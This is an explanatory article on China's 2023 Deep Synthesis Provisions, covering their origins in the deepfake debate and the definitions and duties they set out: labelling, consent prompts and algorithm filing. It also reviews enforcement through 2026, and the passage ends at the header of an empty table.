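# China's Deep Synthesis Provisions: the 2023 rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media

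## How China came to regulate deepfakes, and what "deep synthesis" means

The Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services (the Provisions) are Chinese rules for online services that use algorithms to generate or alter text, sound, images, video and virtual scenes. They took effect on 10 January 2023. Their best-known target is the deepfake, a realistic image, video or recording made with AI that shows something that did not happen. But "deep synthesis" covers much more than deepfakes, from chatbots to the repair of old photographs.

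The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the work on the Provisions and issued them jointly with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees telecommunications, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. According to the official text (CAC, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*, 2022), the CAC adopted the rules at an internal meeting on 3 November 2022, and the heads of all three bodies signed them on 25 November.

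In Chinese law the Provisions are a departmental rule, meaning binding legislation that ministries and agencies issue within their own fields. Departmental rules rank below both laws, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes, and administrative regulations, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issues. Accordingly, Article 1 cites three laws and a State Council regulation as the basis for the Provisions. Under Article 2, a law or administrative regulation prevails wherever it provides otherwise, and Article 22 leaves penalties to those higher texts.

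### From a viral clip to a regulation

The fullest account in English of where the rules came from is *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. It starts with a prank in February 2019, when an internet user called "Face Change Bro" posted a clip from a 1994 television series with the actress Athena Chu's face replaced by that of another actress, Yang Mi. The clip went viral, and viewers argued about copyright, actors' incomes and the ethics of AI. Within two days the poster had removed it and apologised.

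China's legislature was drafting a civil code at the time. On 20 April 2019 its Standing Committee took up a new version of the section on personality rights, which included a clause against using technology to distort a person's picture or mimic their voice. According to *Altering faces via AI deepfake may be outlawed* (Cao, 2019) in China Daily, senior legislator Shen Chunyao said "some authorities" had warned of harm to national security and the public interest as well as to portrait rights.

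The National People's Congress adopted this change as part of the Civil Code on 28 May 2020, by 2,879 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions, according to NPC Observer's *2020 NPC Session A Guide to China's Civil Code* (2020). Sheehan writes that the legislature formally adopted it in June 2019, which would have been a very fast response, but the official record shows that it was still a draft that December. In a progress report to the Standing Committee on 23 December 2019, *《中华人民共和国民法典（草案）》编纂情况的汇报*, Shen (2019) described the personality-rights section as a draft that had been through three readings and was ready to merge into a draft of the whole code. The clause reached the legislature two months after the viral clip and became law fifteen months after it.

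The clause is part of Article 1019 of the final code, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国民法典* (2020). The article forbids anyone to infringe a person's right to their likeness by, among other things, forging it with information technology, and Article 1023 extends similar protection to voices. This private right gives the person in the picture a claim against the forger, but it sets no rules for how the maker of a face-swapping app must build or label the product.

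Such an app, Zao, came out in August 2019 and became the most-downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. Users and journalists soon complained about privacy and misinformation. On 18 November the CAC, the Ministry of Culture and Tourism and the broadcasting regulator issued rules on online audio and video (*网络音视频信息服务管理规定*, 2019), which took effect on 1 January 2020. Sheehan calls them "likely a slapdash response" to the outcry over Zao, a link inferred from the timing. The CAC's published questions and answers on the rules (*就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问*, 2019) give deepfakes as a reason for them but do not mention Zao.

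The 2019 audiovisual rules already contained much of the later regime. Providers and users had to label any "non-genuine" audio or video they made with deep learning, virtual reality or similar technology, and could not use such technology to make or spread fake news. Providers also had to run detection tools and stop transmitting unlabelled material until it carried a label. But the rules did not define "non-genuine", and they applied only to audio and video services for the public, so they did not cover text generators.

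While it was making these rules, the CAC was also trying to learn how the technology worked. Early in 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body of companies, universities and state institutions, to set up a technical committee on AI and online content. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, led the committee, which chose deepfakes as one of its first three subjects. In January 2020 the committee began asking companies to describe their software for making or detecting deepfakes. It also drafted methods for evaluating detectors and built a prototype system for managing fabricated video. Sheehan reconstructs all this from a slide deck on the alliance's website. He presents the committee as a place where the CAC could try out ideas, but does not trace any particular clause on deepfakes to it.

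In December 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee put deepfakes and recommendation algorithms on a long list of subjects that needed rules by 2025. The CAC dealt with recommendation algorithms first, in rules of 31 December 2021, and on 28 January 2022 it alone published a draft on deep synthesis. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) gives the draft in Chinese and English, with the CAC's explanatory note in Chinese. In the note, the CAC cites the Party's call for rules on deepfakes and presents the draft as a more systematic successor to earlier rules, including those of 2019. It also mentions visits to companies, research institutes and universities, and a series of expert seminars, but names no participants. The final text followed ten months after the draft.

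### Why the rules do not use the word "deepfake"

The 2020 Party document used the Chinese word for deepfake, 深度伪造 (literally "deep forgery"), while the Provisions use 深度合成 ("deep synthesis"). In his summary, Sheehan credits "Chinese technology companies" with the switch, but the only company whose role he documents is Tencent. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and a large games, film and streaming business, so it had obvious commercial reasons to want AI-generated media to keep a good reputation.

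In May 2020 the Tencent Research Institute, Tencent's in-house think tank, published a report on AI-generated content. According to Sheehan's summary, the institute dismissed "deepfake" as an "amateur and unscientific" name for the whole field and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. It accepted that the technology brought risks of fraud, misinformation and election interference, and that some regulation might be necessary, but asked governments not to rush. The institute continued to promote the term in July with an article, *“AI深度合成”首次纳入民法典* (2020), whose title means "'AI deep synthesis' included in the Civil Code for the first time". This was a generous reading of the Code, because Article 1019 uses the verb 伪造 ("forge"), which is also half of the Chinese word for deepfake.

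Sheehan's evidence for Tencent's influence is a search of Chinese state media. He found no use of "deep synthesis" before the May 2020 report, some use over the next eighteen months, and then the CAC's draft with the term in its title. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), he wrote that Tencent "managed to introduce and popularize" the term. He is more careful in the 2024 paper, where he writes that how the term got into the drafting "remains a mystery". Tencent may have lobbied for it, he says, or officials may simply have picked it up from policy debate.

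This caution suits the method, which Sheehan calls reverse engineering. He traces the distinctive terms of a finished regulation back through the state press, using the number of articles as a rough proxy for the Party's interest. This works well for dating a rare term and finding its early users. It cannot show what officials read or said to each other while drafting, and a word that appears first in a company's report and later in a regulation may have reached the drafters in many ways. Sheehan reports no testimony from people involved in the drafting about "deep synthesis", whereas for the rules on recommendation algorithms, advisers to the drafters told him that a magazine exposé about delivery riders had prompted the clause on workers.

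He also argues that Chinese discussion of deepfakes drew heavily on American research. Almost every early state media article on the subject cited some. The first, in Science and Technology Daily in August 2018, described a project by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to identify fake videos. A Beijing Youth Daily piece on Face Change Bro cited a video explainer from the Carnegie Endowment (Sheehan's own employer), and others cited New York University research or the fake Obama video by BuzzFeed and the director Jordan Peele. These citations are good evidence of what Chinese journalists were reading, but weak evidence of what influenced the text of the Provisions. The closest thing to official confirmation is a line in the CAC's note on the draft, which mentions study of problems and regulation "at home and abroad" without naming a country.

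The new word's effect on the scope of the rules is harder to establish. Sheehan suggests that Tencent's report may have partly backfired. Regulators had been thinking mainly about face swaps, and the report's many examples of good uses also drew their attention to text generation and image enhancement. They adopted Tencent's milder word but regulated a much wider field. Sheehan allows that they may have planned broad rules anyway, and the older texts give some support for this. The 2019 audiovisual rules already covered any "non-genuine" audio or video, whether or not it showed a face, and their phrase "deep learning, virtual reality" reappears in the definition of deep synthesis. The recommendation rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), also list algorithms of the "generation and synthesis" type. Tencent's report may help explain why the Provisions cover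 text and photo repair, but the CAC was already looking well beyond face swaps before the report came out.

### The definition

Article 23 defines deep synthesis technology as technology that uses generative or synthesising algorithms, such as deep learning and virtual reality, to make text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes or other online information. The definition includes, but is "not limited to", six listed groups of techniques.

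| What the technique generates or edits | Examples in Article 23 |
|---|---|
| Text | Passage generation, style conversion, question-and-answer dialogue |
| Speech | Text-to-speech, voice conversion, editing of voice attributes |
| Other sound | Music generation, editing of background sound |
| Biometric features in images and video | Face generation, face swapping, editing of personal attributes, manipulation of faces and posture |
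| Other features of images and video | Image generation, enhancement and restoration |
| Digital characters and virtual scenes | 3D reconstruction, digital simulation |

The definition depends only on the technique and the kind of output. The result does not have to be realistic or false, or depict a real person, and the maker's intentions do not matter. The list grew between the draft and the final text. In the January 2022 draft, the fifth group covered only the editing of existing pictures, and "image generation" and "digital characters" were missing.

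Article 23 also defines three roles. A provider is an organisation or person that offers a deep synthesis service. A technical supporter supplies the technology behind the service. A user is an organisation or person that uses the service to make, copy, publish or spread information. If a company licenses its voice-cloning model to an audiobook app, and a publisher uses the app to produce a recording, the company is the technical supporter, the app's operator is the provider and the publisher is the user. Someone who only listens to the book has none of these roles. A company that runs a chatbot on its own model and also licenses the model to others is both a provider and a technical supporter.

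The draft had counted technical supporters as providers, which would have given them all of a provider's duties. The final text separates the two and gives providers most of the duties, including labelling. Technical supporters share only some of them, such as filing algorithms and prompting users to get consent before editing someone's face or voice. The final text also allows individuals to be providers, where the draft had mentioned only organisations, so the rules cover a hobbyist who puts a face-swapping site online.

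Deep synthesis covers every deepfake made with a face-swapping or voice-cloning service, but it also covers things nobody would call deepfakes, such as a computer-written song or a sharpened holiday photo.

Generative AI is a closer match, and Sheehan treats deep synthesis as an earlier name for it. That is right for most purposes, but the two terms don't cover exactly the same technology. "Generative AI" usually refers to models that learn from data to produce new content, whereas Article 23 also covers virtual reality, digital simulation and the enhancement of existing pictures. The overlap is largest for text. The draft of January 2022 included question-and-answer dialogue, as did the final text, which the three bodies signed on 25 November that year, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. China thus had a rule covering chatbots before most people had used one, but the CAC soon judged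 it insufficient and wrote the Generative AI Measures of 2023.

### Four test cases

The Provisions apply only when someone uses deep synthesis, as defined in Article 23, within China to provide an "internet information service", as Article 2 requires.

A public chatbot that writes its own answers easily meets both conditions. A customer-service bot that only retrieves stock replies probably does not, because it doesn't generate any content.

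An online tool for restoring old photographs is covered too, since Article 23 names image restoration. If the tool rebuilds a blurred face, it arguably falls into the category for biometric features, which carries stricter duties. The rules apply even when the customer only wants a more accurate picture of a grandparent and doesn't intend to deceive anyone. But they cover internet information services, and the same software running offline on a home computer is much harder to describe as one.

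It is less clear whether the Provisions cover a text generator that a firm builds on its own network for staff only. The technique qualifies, but the firm does not seem to be providing an internet information service. The 2019 audiovisual rules excluded such tools by covering only services for the public. The Provisions do not state this limit or expressly exempt internal use, though the firm has a good argument that they do not apply. If the firm instead rents the tool from an online vendor in China, the vendor seems to be a provider and the firm a user.

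Whether the rules cover a foreign service depends partly on the phrase "within the territory of the People's Republic of China", which is in the Chinese text of Article 2 but missing from the English translation in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). A website that a foreign company runs from abroad, with no business in China, seems to fall outside that phrase even if some people in China can open it. It is unclear from the text whether a service run from abroad but aimed at Chinese customers is covered. If a Chinese company builds an app on a foreign model and offers it in China, that company is plainly a provider. The foreign developer then fits the definition of a technical supporter, which has no nationality test, but the draft of Article 2 expressly extended the rules to technical support within China and the final version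 dropped those words.

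## What the Provisions require

Most of the duties are in Articles 6 to 20, and one example covers nearly all of them. Chen downloads a face-swapping app, uploads a photo of a friend named Wu, puts Wu's face on the hero of a film scene and posts the clip online. The company that runs the app is the provider. It rents the face-swapping model from a second company, the technical supporter. Chen is the user, and Wu has no role under the Provisions.

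### One face swap, step by step

Several duties apply before Chen sees the app. Article 15 requires both companies to assess the tool's security because it edits faces. In practice, both will also have to file their algorithms with the CAC under Article 19. Article 13 requires the app store to check the app's assessment and filing. If an app breaks the rules, the store must refuse to list it, issue a warning, suspend it or remove it.

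When Chen signs up, the provider must verify Chen's real identity (Article 9) and conspicuously notify Chen that users have their own information-security duties (Article 8). For the face swap, both the provider and the technical supporter must prompt Chen to tell Wu about the edit and get Wu's consent (Article 14), but it is up to Chen to ask. The technical supporter never deals with Chen, so it can presumably give this prompt only through the provider's app, for instance by building the notice into its software.

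The provider must review both the uploaded photo and the finished clip (Article 10), embed a mark in the clip and keep a log (Article 16), and add a visible label if the clip could mislead the public (Article 17). Chen may not remove the mark or the label (Article 18), and may not use the clip for anything illegal or as fake news (Article 6). If the provider finds that the clip is spreading a falsehood, it must correct the falsehood and report it (Article 11). The provider must also give Wu a way to complain, with a published procedure and a deadline for replies (Article 12).

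If Chen posts the clip on a video site run by another company, and that site offers no deep synthesis service of its own, hardly any of these requirements apply to the site. The detection and labelling duties in the 2019 audiovisual rules fill part of this gap.

### The embedded mark and the visible label

Article 16 applies to everything that users generate or edit with the service, whether or not it could fool anyone. The provider must use technical measures to add a mark that does not affect use. The official text does not specify the mark's format, what it must record, or whether it must survive compression. The mark does not have to be invisible, so a small logo in a corner arguably meets the wording. The CAC did not settle the format until the Labelling Measures of 2025.

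Article 17 deals with labels that people can notice. It requires one where any of five types of service might confuse or mislead the public:

1. text services that imitate a person, such as chatbots and writing tools;
2. speech services that synthesise or imitate voices, or significantly change the traits that identify a speaker;
3. image and video services that generate, swap or manipulate faces or posture, or significantly change the traits that identify a person;
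4. services that generate or edit realistic immersive scenes;
5. other services that generate content or significantly alter it.

In the Chinese text, the third type covers pictures of people in general, so it includes Chen's swap with a real friend's face. The English translation in AGORA uses the narrower term "virtual persons".

The fifth type is a catch-all that leaves little outside the list except services that change existing material only slightly, such as noise removal. Providers of those services need only offer a labelling function and tell users that they can use it. Whether a provider must apply labels itself therefore depends mainly on whether the public might be misled, and Article 17 leaves open whether this test applies to each clip or to the service as a whole. A provider can hardly predict who will see each clip and in what context, so the safe course is to label everything.

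A beauty filter that runs on deep learning is a face-editing tool, so its provider must add the embedded mark and show the consent prompt. Smoothing someone's skin probably does not "significantly" change the traits that identify them, so the optional label should be enough. If the filter reshapes the jaw and eyes until friends would not recognise the face, the label is mandatory. The Provisions give no measure of "significantly", and many filters let users adjust the strength of the effect, so the same filter may need the label at some settings and not at others.

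The Provisions make no exception for satire. A clip of a film star's head on a dancing cartoon cat would fool nobody, so the optional label is probably enough. A realistic clip of a mayor announcing a tax on umbrellas needs a visible label, even if it is meant as a joke, because people who see it out of context may believe it. Even with a label, the clip can still breach Article 6 if it counts as fake news.

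A tool that writes a whole article needs the visible label if readers could mistake the result for a person's work, but a spelling checker does not. Many people do something in between, such as having a chatbot draft a letter and then rewriting half of it, and Article 17 sets no threshold for that. Labels on text are also easy to lose, because a user can copy a chatbot's answer without the notice the provider shows beside it.

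Whether this kind of copying is illegal depends on Article 18, which forbids any organisation or individual to delete, alter or conceal either kind of label by "technical measures". The ban applies even to people who never used the service, such as a stranger who downloads Chen's clip and crops out the label. Copying and pasting probably does not count as a technical measure. Article 18 does not mention intent, so it is also unclear whether a website breaks the rule if it compresses a video and accidentally destroys the embedded mark.

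### Real names and consent

Under Article 9, a provider must verify a user's identity before letting them publish through its service. It can do this by mobile phone number, identity card number, a company's social credit code or the state's online identity service. The provider therefore knows who Chen is but nothing about Wu.

Article 14 is meant to protect people in Wu's position. Providers and technical supporters that offer editing of faces, voices or other biometric information must prompt the user to inform the person concerned and obtain that person's "separate consent", meaning consent to this particular use and not just to general terms. But the companies have complied once they have shown the prompt. They do not have to contact Wu, ask Chen for proof or block the edit if Wu refuses. Chen can dismiss the notice and carry on, as anyone planning a fraud would.

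A duty to verify consent would be much stronger. The provider would need some evidence before the edit went ahead, perhaps a live face scan or a recorded statement from Wu. It would also have to collect biometric data from people who had never signed up for the app, and the method would fail for anyone who is dead or appears only in old footage. The prompt avoids these problems by leaving the matter to Chen. It still makes it harder for Chen to plead ignorance if Wu sues under the Civil Code's article on likeness, and the provider's records can show who made the clip.

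Another gap is that Article 14 mentions only editing biometric information, whereas Article 15 covers tools that "generate or edit" it. A service that clones a voice from a short sample and uses it to produce new sentences is arguably generating speech, so Article 14 may not cover it, even though the person whose voice is copied could be harmed just as much.

### Content rules, and the case for and against them

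Article 10 requires providers to review users' inputs and the results, by software or by hand. This goes further than ordinary moderation of posts, because the provider has to check Chen's clip even if Chen never publishes it. Providers must also keep a library of features for recognising "illegal and negative" content. When they find such content, they must act on it, keep records, report to the authorities and take steps against the user, from a warning to closing the account. "Negative" is a separate category from "illegal", so providers have to look for material that no law forbids.

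Article 11 sets out a rumour-correction duty. When a provider discovers that someone has used deep synthesis to make or spread false information, it must take measures to refute the information, save the records and report the case. Removing the item does not by itself fulfil this duty.

Article 6 bans anyone from using deep synthesis to make or spread information that laws or administrative regulations prohibit, or for prohibited activities such as endangering national security or harming the nation's image. A Carnegie Endowment summary (2024) describes this as a duty on AI providers to ensure that content does not harm the "nation's image". The Chinese text is a little narrower, since it describes these as activities that laws and administrative regulations already prohibit. Article 6 also bans using deep synthesis for fake news, and it does not tie that ban to other laws. People may repost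 news made with deep synthesis only if it comes from a recognised source outlet for online news, so they may not repost an ordinary blogger's AI-made report even if it is accurate.

The Provisions do not define the key terms "fake news", "negative" information or the nation's image, which is the main reason critics say they chill lawful speech. A provider risks a penalty if it lets a forbidden clip through but loses at most a customer if it blocks a lawful one, so it has good reason to block anything doubtful. Users know that the provider holds their identity and a log of what they made, and some will drop a political joke that no law forbids. Critics also object on privacy grounds, because the provider holds names, faces and unpublished drafts in one place, where they could leak, and Article 21 obliges it to give inspectors data and technical support.

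The regulators' case for the rules starts with the aims in Article 1, which include protecting national security, the public interest and people's lawful rights. Article 7 also requires service providers to have a system for preventing telecom and online fraud. Someone who wants to clone a voice and ask the speaker's relatives for money may be deterred if the app has their identity card number, and police can use that number to begin tracing them if they go ahead. A visible label can also warn the victim.

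This is a reasonable argument for real names and logs, but a much weaker one for the vaguer content bans. Cloning a voice to steal money is fraud with or without a rule about the nation's image. Even the real-name check works only on people who use a compliant service under their own name, and a determined criminal can run the software offline or borrow someone else's phone number. Law-abiding users are the most likely to stay within the system and to be careful about what they make there. These incentives are fairly clear from the text, but it doesn't show how strongly people respond to them.

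### Two security assessments and a filing

Three of the duties on companies are easy to confuse.

| Duty | Who must do it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment of a tool (Article 15) | Providers and technical supporters | The tool generates or edits faces, voices or other biometric information, or special objects and scenes that may involve national security, the nation's image or the public interest |
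| Security assessment of a launch (Article 20) | Providers | A new product, application or function has "public opinion properties or capacity for social mobilization" |
| Algorithm filing (Article 19) | Providers and technical supporters | The provider's service has those properties or that capacity; technical supporters follow the same rule by analogy |

A company can carry out the Article 15 assessment itself or hire a professional body. Article 20 refers to other state rules for its assessment procedure. Chen's app probably needs both assessments, the Article 15 one because it edits faces and the Article 20 one because it is a new service for the public.

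The phrase about public opinion and social mobilisation refers to services that can influence what the public thinks or get people to act together. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, note that the regulations do not define the phrase explicitly. In practice, they write, the filing duty covers all public-facing AI services in China, including chatbots, image generators and programming interfaces open to users. Providers of even harmless public tools, such as a birthday card maker, would therefore be wise to file.

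Article 19 requires technical supporters to file "with reference to" the rule for providers, so it is somewhat unclear whether they must file when their own service has no public reach. The law firm Han Kun applies the same test to both groups in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). AGORA's English version doesn't resolve the question, because it adds providers to the sentence about technical supporters and omits the reference to the 2021 recommendation rules, which contain the filing procedure.

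### A filing on paper and in practice

The recommendation rules require a filing, which normally just informs the regulator, rather than a licence, which a company would need before starting. According to Guangzhou's official guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a provider has ten working days after the service starts to file. The guide lists four main documents: a letter of commitment, a statement of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report and the text for publication.

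This grace period is of little use to an app, because Article 13 requires the app store to check the filing. Pi and colleagues report that some stores have removed non-compliant apps and now ask for an algorithm filing number with each new listing. They classify the Chinese register as "pre-market approval", in contrast to Britain's register of government algorithms, where a department can use a tool without registering it. Journalists also treat filings as permits. Feng called a new list from the CAC a batch of approvals in *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms from the likes of Baidu, Alibaba*.

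Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, also says that filing comes before launch, and puts the usual wait at two to five months. Her estimate covers filings under both the Deep Synthesis Provisions and the Generative AI Measures. According to Pi and colleagues, deep synthesis filing is a standard online process, while generative AI filing involves consultations and testing with local CAC offices, so a face-swapping app may get through faster. The filing works much like a licence, though Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions.

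The public sees very little of what companies submit. Companies give the CAC the identity of the person responsible for the algorithm, technical details, a security self-assessment on a template for their type of algorithm, their number of monthly users, and their measures to protect minors. The CAC publishes only the algorithm's name and category, the company, the product, the main purpose and the filing number. When the register was new, the Carnegie Endowment (2022) had to work out much of the register's design from the online instruction manual. For Chen's app, Wu could find out who runs it and roughly what the algorithm does, but not what risks the company had found or how it planned to deal with them.

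The register is an imperfect record even for regulators. Qian found that companies rarely refile when they update a model, so a single "DeepSeek" entry covers V3 and R1, two quite different models from the Chinese developer of that name. An assessment can therefore be out of date while the filing number still looks valid.

### How many algorithms companies have filed

The CAC published its first list of deep synthesis filings in June 2023, with 41 algorithms. The list Feng reported in August 2024 had 487 and included products from foreign firms such as HP. By April 2025 the total was 3,234, according to Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, which combined the published lists.

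For November 2025, Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithms of all kinds from 3,787 organisations. Their two generative categories, for service providers and technical support, made up 67.3% and 20.0% of the total. These categories correspond to the two roles in the Provisions, which suggests roughly 5,100 deep synthesis filings, or slightly fewer if the count includes some filings under the Generative AI Measures. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* records five more batches in 2026, the nineteenth and latest on 30 October. If companies kept filing at the 2025 pace of about 260 a month, the total is now an estimated 8,000 or so. A separate list covers generative AI services, 1,245 of which had completed filing by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

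These figures are better evidence of compliance than of technical progress. Many entries are simple tools, such as one that makes product pictures for online shops. Local governments also pay companies to file. Pi and colleagues mention subsidies in Shenzhen of up to 1 million yuan per algorithm, and Qian found similar rewards for AI models in dozens of cities. Some companies may have filed for the money, including for services that hardly needed filing. The lists also leave out internal tools and public services whose operators ignored the rule, so they cannot show what share of companies comply.

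On 9 November 2026 the CAC opened a single online system for generative AI, algorithm, deep synthesis and blockchain filings, and closed the separate algorithm and blockchain systems. Its notice, *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026), lists easier online filing and searching for companies and the public as one of the aims. Public searching would be a real change, since Pi and colleagues had found only batches of Word documents that readers had to download and combine. The notice does not change who must file or what the CAC will publish about each algorithm.

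## How the rules have been enforced

The Provisions let regulators suspend services but set no fines. Article 21 lets the CAC, the telecoms authorities and the police inspect deep synthesis services. If they find a relatively large information-security risk, they can require the provider and its technical supporter to stop updating content, close registration to new users or suspend other services. Under the official wording, such a risk is enough, so a company could face suspension without having broken any particular duty.

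Under Article 22, providers and technical supporters who violate the Provisions face penalties under "relevant laws and administrative regulations", and heavier ones if the consequences are serious. The police deal with public-order violations and crimes. The penalty rule does not mention users or app stores, but the rule on police action can apply to anyone.

The January 2022 draft set default penalties for cases where no higher law set one. In DigiChina's translation, the CAC or a provincial office would issue a warning, set a deadline for correction and suspend the business concerned in the meantime. If the company refused, or the case was serious, it would also face a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. These penalties covered the duties on labels, embedded marks, content review and rumour correction, among others.

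The final text of the Provisions dropped a proposed fine of 100,000 yuan. The fine would have mattered little to a large platform, but regulators could have imposed it for failings such as a missing embedded mark. They can now fine a company for such a failing only if it has also broken a law or administrative regulation.

The most obvious law to apply is the Cybersecurity Law, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress amended on 28 October 2025. The changes took effect on 1 January 2026. If a network operator fails to stop or remove prohibited content, regulators can now issue a warning and impose a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 500,000 and 2 million yuan if the operator refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious, and to between 2 million and 10 million yuan if the effects are especially serious. Before the amendment, the maximum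 fine for this violation was 500,000 yuan. Regulators can also close the website or app, revoke the operator's licence and fine the managers responsible.

These amounts apply to content that the law prohibits. A harmless holiday video without a label is not prohibited content, so it is much less clear what fine, if any, its provider would face under the Cybersecurity Law.

### The Gansu train crash

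The first well-known case involved a user. In April 2023, internet police in the north-western province of Gansu noticed an article claiming that a local train accident had killed nine people on 25 April. There had been no accident. Zheng's *China detains man for allegedly generating fake train crash news* reports that more than 20 accounts had posted the article at the same time on Baijiahao, a blogging platform run by the search company Baidu, though reports differ on the number. The posts had more than 15,000 clicks by the time the police saw them.

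The police traced the article to a company in Shenzhen owned by a man surnamed Hong. About ten days later they searched his home and computer and detained him. They said he had fed elements of old news reports into ChatGPT to get different versions of the same story, which helped him get past Baijiahao's check for duplicate articles. The police announced the case on 7 May.

The police mentioned the Provisions in their announcement, and Zheng describes the case as the first publicly known detention since the rules took effect. But the police held Hong on suspicion of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a broad public-order offence in the Criminal Law that normally carries up to five years in prison. That offence is much older than the Provisions, and Hong could have faced the same charge if he had written all the articles himself.

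The Provisions cover services provided within China, and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there, so Hong may not have been using a "deep synthesis service" in the legal sense. If the Provisions did apply, the relevant duty was the Article 6 ban on using deep synthesis for fake news, which binds users as well as providers. The criminal charge did not depend on whether the Provisions applied.

The case therefore shows very little about the duties on providers. The Gansu police had no practical way to reach OpenAI, and Baidu had only hosted the articles. Nobody had to decide whether a provider had checked a user's identity, reviewed the text or added a label. The police found Hong by tracing the accounts that posted the story, as they could have done with any rumour.

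### Penalties on providers

On 16 September 2025 the CAC published ten examples of recent enforcement, including a case against a Zhejiang company whose app swapped faces in photos and videos and made still pictures dance and speak. The law firm Merits & Tree reported in its monthly AI newsletter that the company had not carried out the required security assessment or conspicuously labelled the results. The CAC found violations of the Provisions, the Generative AI Measures, the 2021 recommendation rules and a separate set of rules on security assessments. Merits & Tree used AI to prepare parts of the newsletter, but Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* (2025) confirms the date, the number of cases and that the Zhejiang company was among them.

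This app was very similar to the one Chen used in the earlier example, and here the regulator did cite the Provisions against a provider. It ordered app stores to remove the app, and the newsletter mentions no fine. For a small company that depends on app stores, removal may well be worse than a fine of 100,000 yuan. Removal is also quick, because the regulator only has to instruct a few stores.

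Two months later the CAC acted against a group of apps over labels alone. By then the more detailed Labelling Measures were in force. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025), a law firm's newsletter for November and December, summarises the notice of 25 November. Some providers had not put visible labels on what their tools made, or had left them out of exported files. Others had not put the required information in the file's metadata, or had put it in the wrong place. Some platforms that only host content had not checked for these hidden labels or warned viewers. The CAC summoned the operators, set deadlines for correction and had apps taken down.

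The best-known companies to face action over labels belong to ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced that three ByteDance products had not properly labelled AI-generated content: Jianying (the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut), Maoxiang (where users create and talk to virtual characters) and Jimeng (a website for making content with AI). Jiang (2026) reported in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* that the regulator had found the problems during recent inspections.

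The CAC cites the Cybersecurity Law, the Generative AI Measures and the Labelling Measures in an English version of the notice, GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026). It does not mention the Provisions, although all three products offer deep synthesis and the failings described seem to breach Article 16 or 17 as well. The list of rules is open-ended both there and in TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026), so the CAC may have found other violations that it did not name. But it evidently did not need the Provisions to make its case, as the Labelling Measures describe the duty more precisely and the Cybersecurity Law provides the penalties.

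The CAC had local officials summon the operators, order corrections, issue warnings and punish those responsible. Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details. The announcement leaves unclear whether anyone paid a fine, how many unlabelled items the inspectors found, and whether the labels were missing or just hard to see.

Enforcement against missing filings is harder to trace than enforcement against missing labels. In Shanghai, the local CAC office made unregistered AI services one of six targets of a drive that began in late April 2025. By 12 June it had removed more than 820,000 posts, penalised more than 1,400 accounts and taken down about 2,700 AI agents (chatbots and similar tools that users build on a larger platform), according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). The other targets included "undressing" tools and unauthorised cloning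 of faces and voices, and the totals do not show how many services the office acted against only because they had not filed.

When authorities announced substantial fines for synthetic media, they used other laws and punished the people who used the tools. In October 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation, which polices advertising, published two such cases, described in Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) for September and October. One company used AI to invent the "56th generation" heir to a traditional ointment recipe and was fined 1.2 million yuan. Another imitated a famous presenter to sell food with supposed healing powers and was fined 200,000 yuan. Neither fine was for AI alone, since the first company was also advertising an unapproved medical device and the second was making false health claims.

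Victims can also sue without relying on the Provisions. On 10 September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court presented eight model AI cases, which Merits & Tree also summarised. In one, the court held that swapping faces in a video of a person without permission infringed that person's rights over their personal information. In another, a merchant shared liability for a promotion that used an AI copy of a celebrity's voice. Such a claim may be more useful to someone in Wu's position than the consent prompt in Article 14.

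### The campaigns and their figures

Most of the CAC's published figures come from campaigns in which it tells platforms to look for certain kinds of content over a few weeks or months. The first big campaign on AI began on 30 April 2025 and was to last three months. According to Wininger's *China Launches Special Campaign* (2025), the first phase dealt with illegal AI tools, labelling and the platforms' ability to detect synthetic content. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) reports that the results of that phase included more than 3,500 AI products.

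The 2026 campaign was planned to run for four months in two stages, as GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action* reported at its launch. Its targets were broader and included violent or vulgar material and content harmful to minors. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives the totals announced on 2 September, including more than 2,400 websites and apps. The totals cover the whole campaign up to that point, not just its second stage, as 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) shows.

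Regulators also took shorter actions, each on a single problem. *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (TechNode, 2026) covers one from February 2026 on unlabeled content. Two others, a year apart, dealt with AI impersonation of public figures. Jiang (2025), in *China moves against AI-generated misleading marketing content*, and Bird & Bird report the first, and the CAC's notice of 6 November 2026 reports the second.

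| Action | Main target | Items removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
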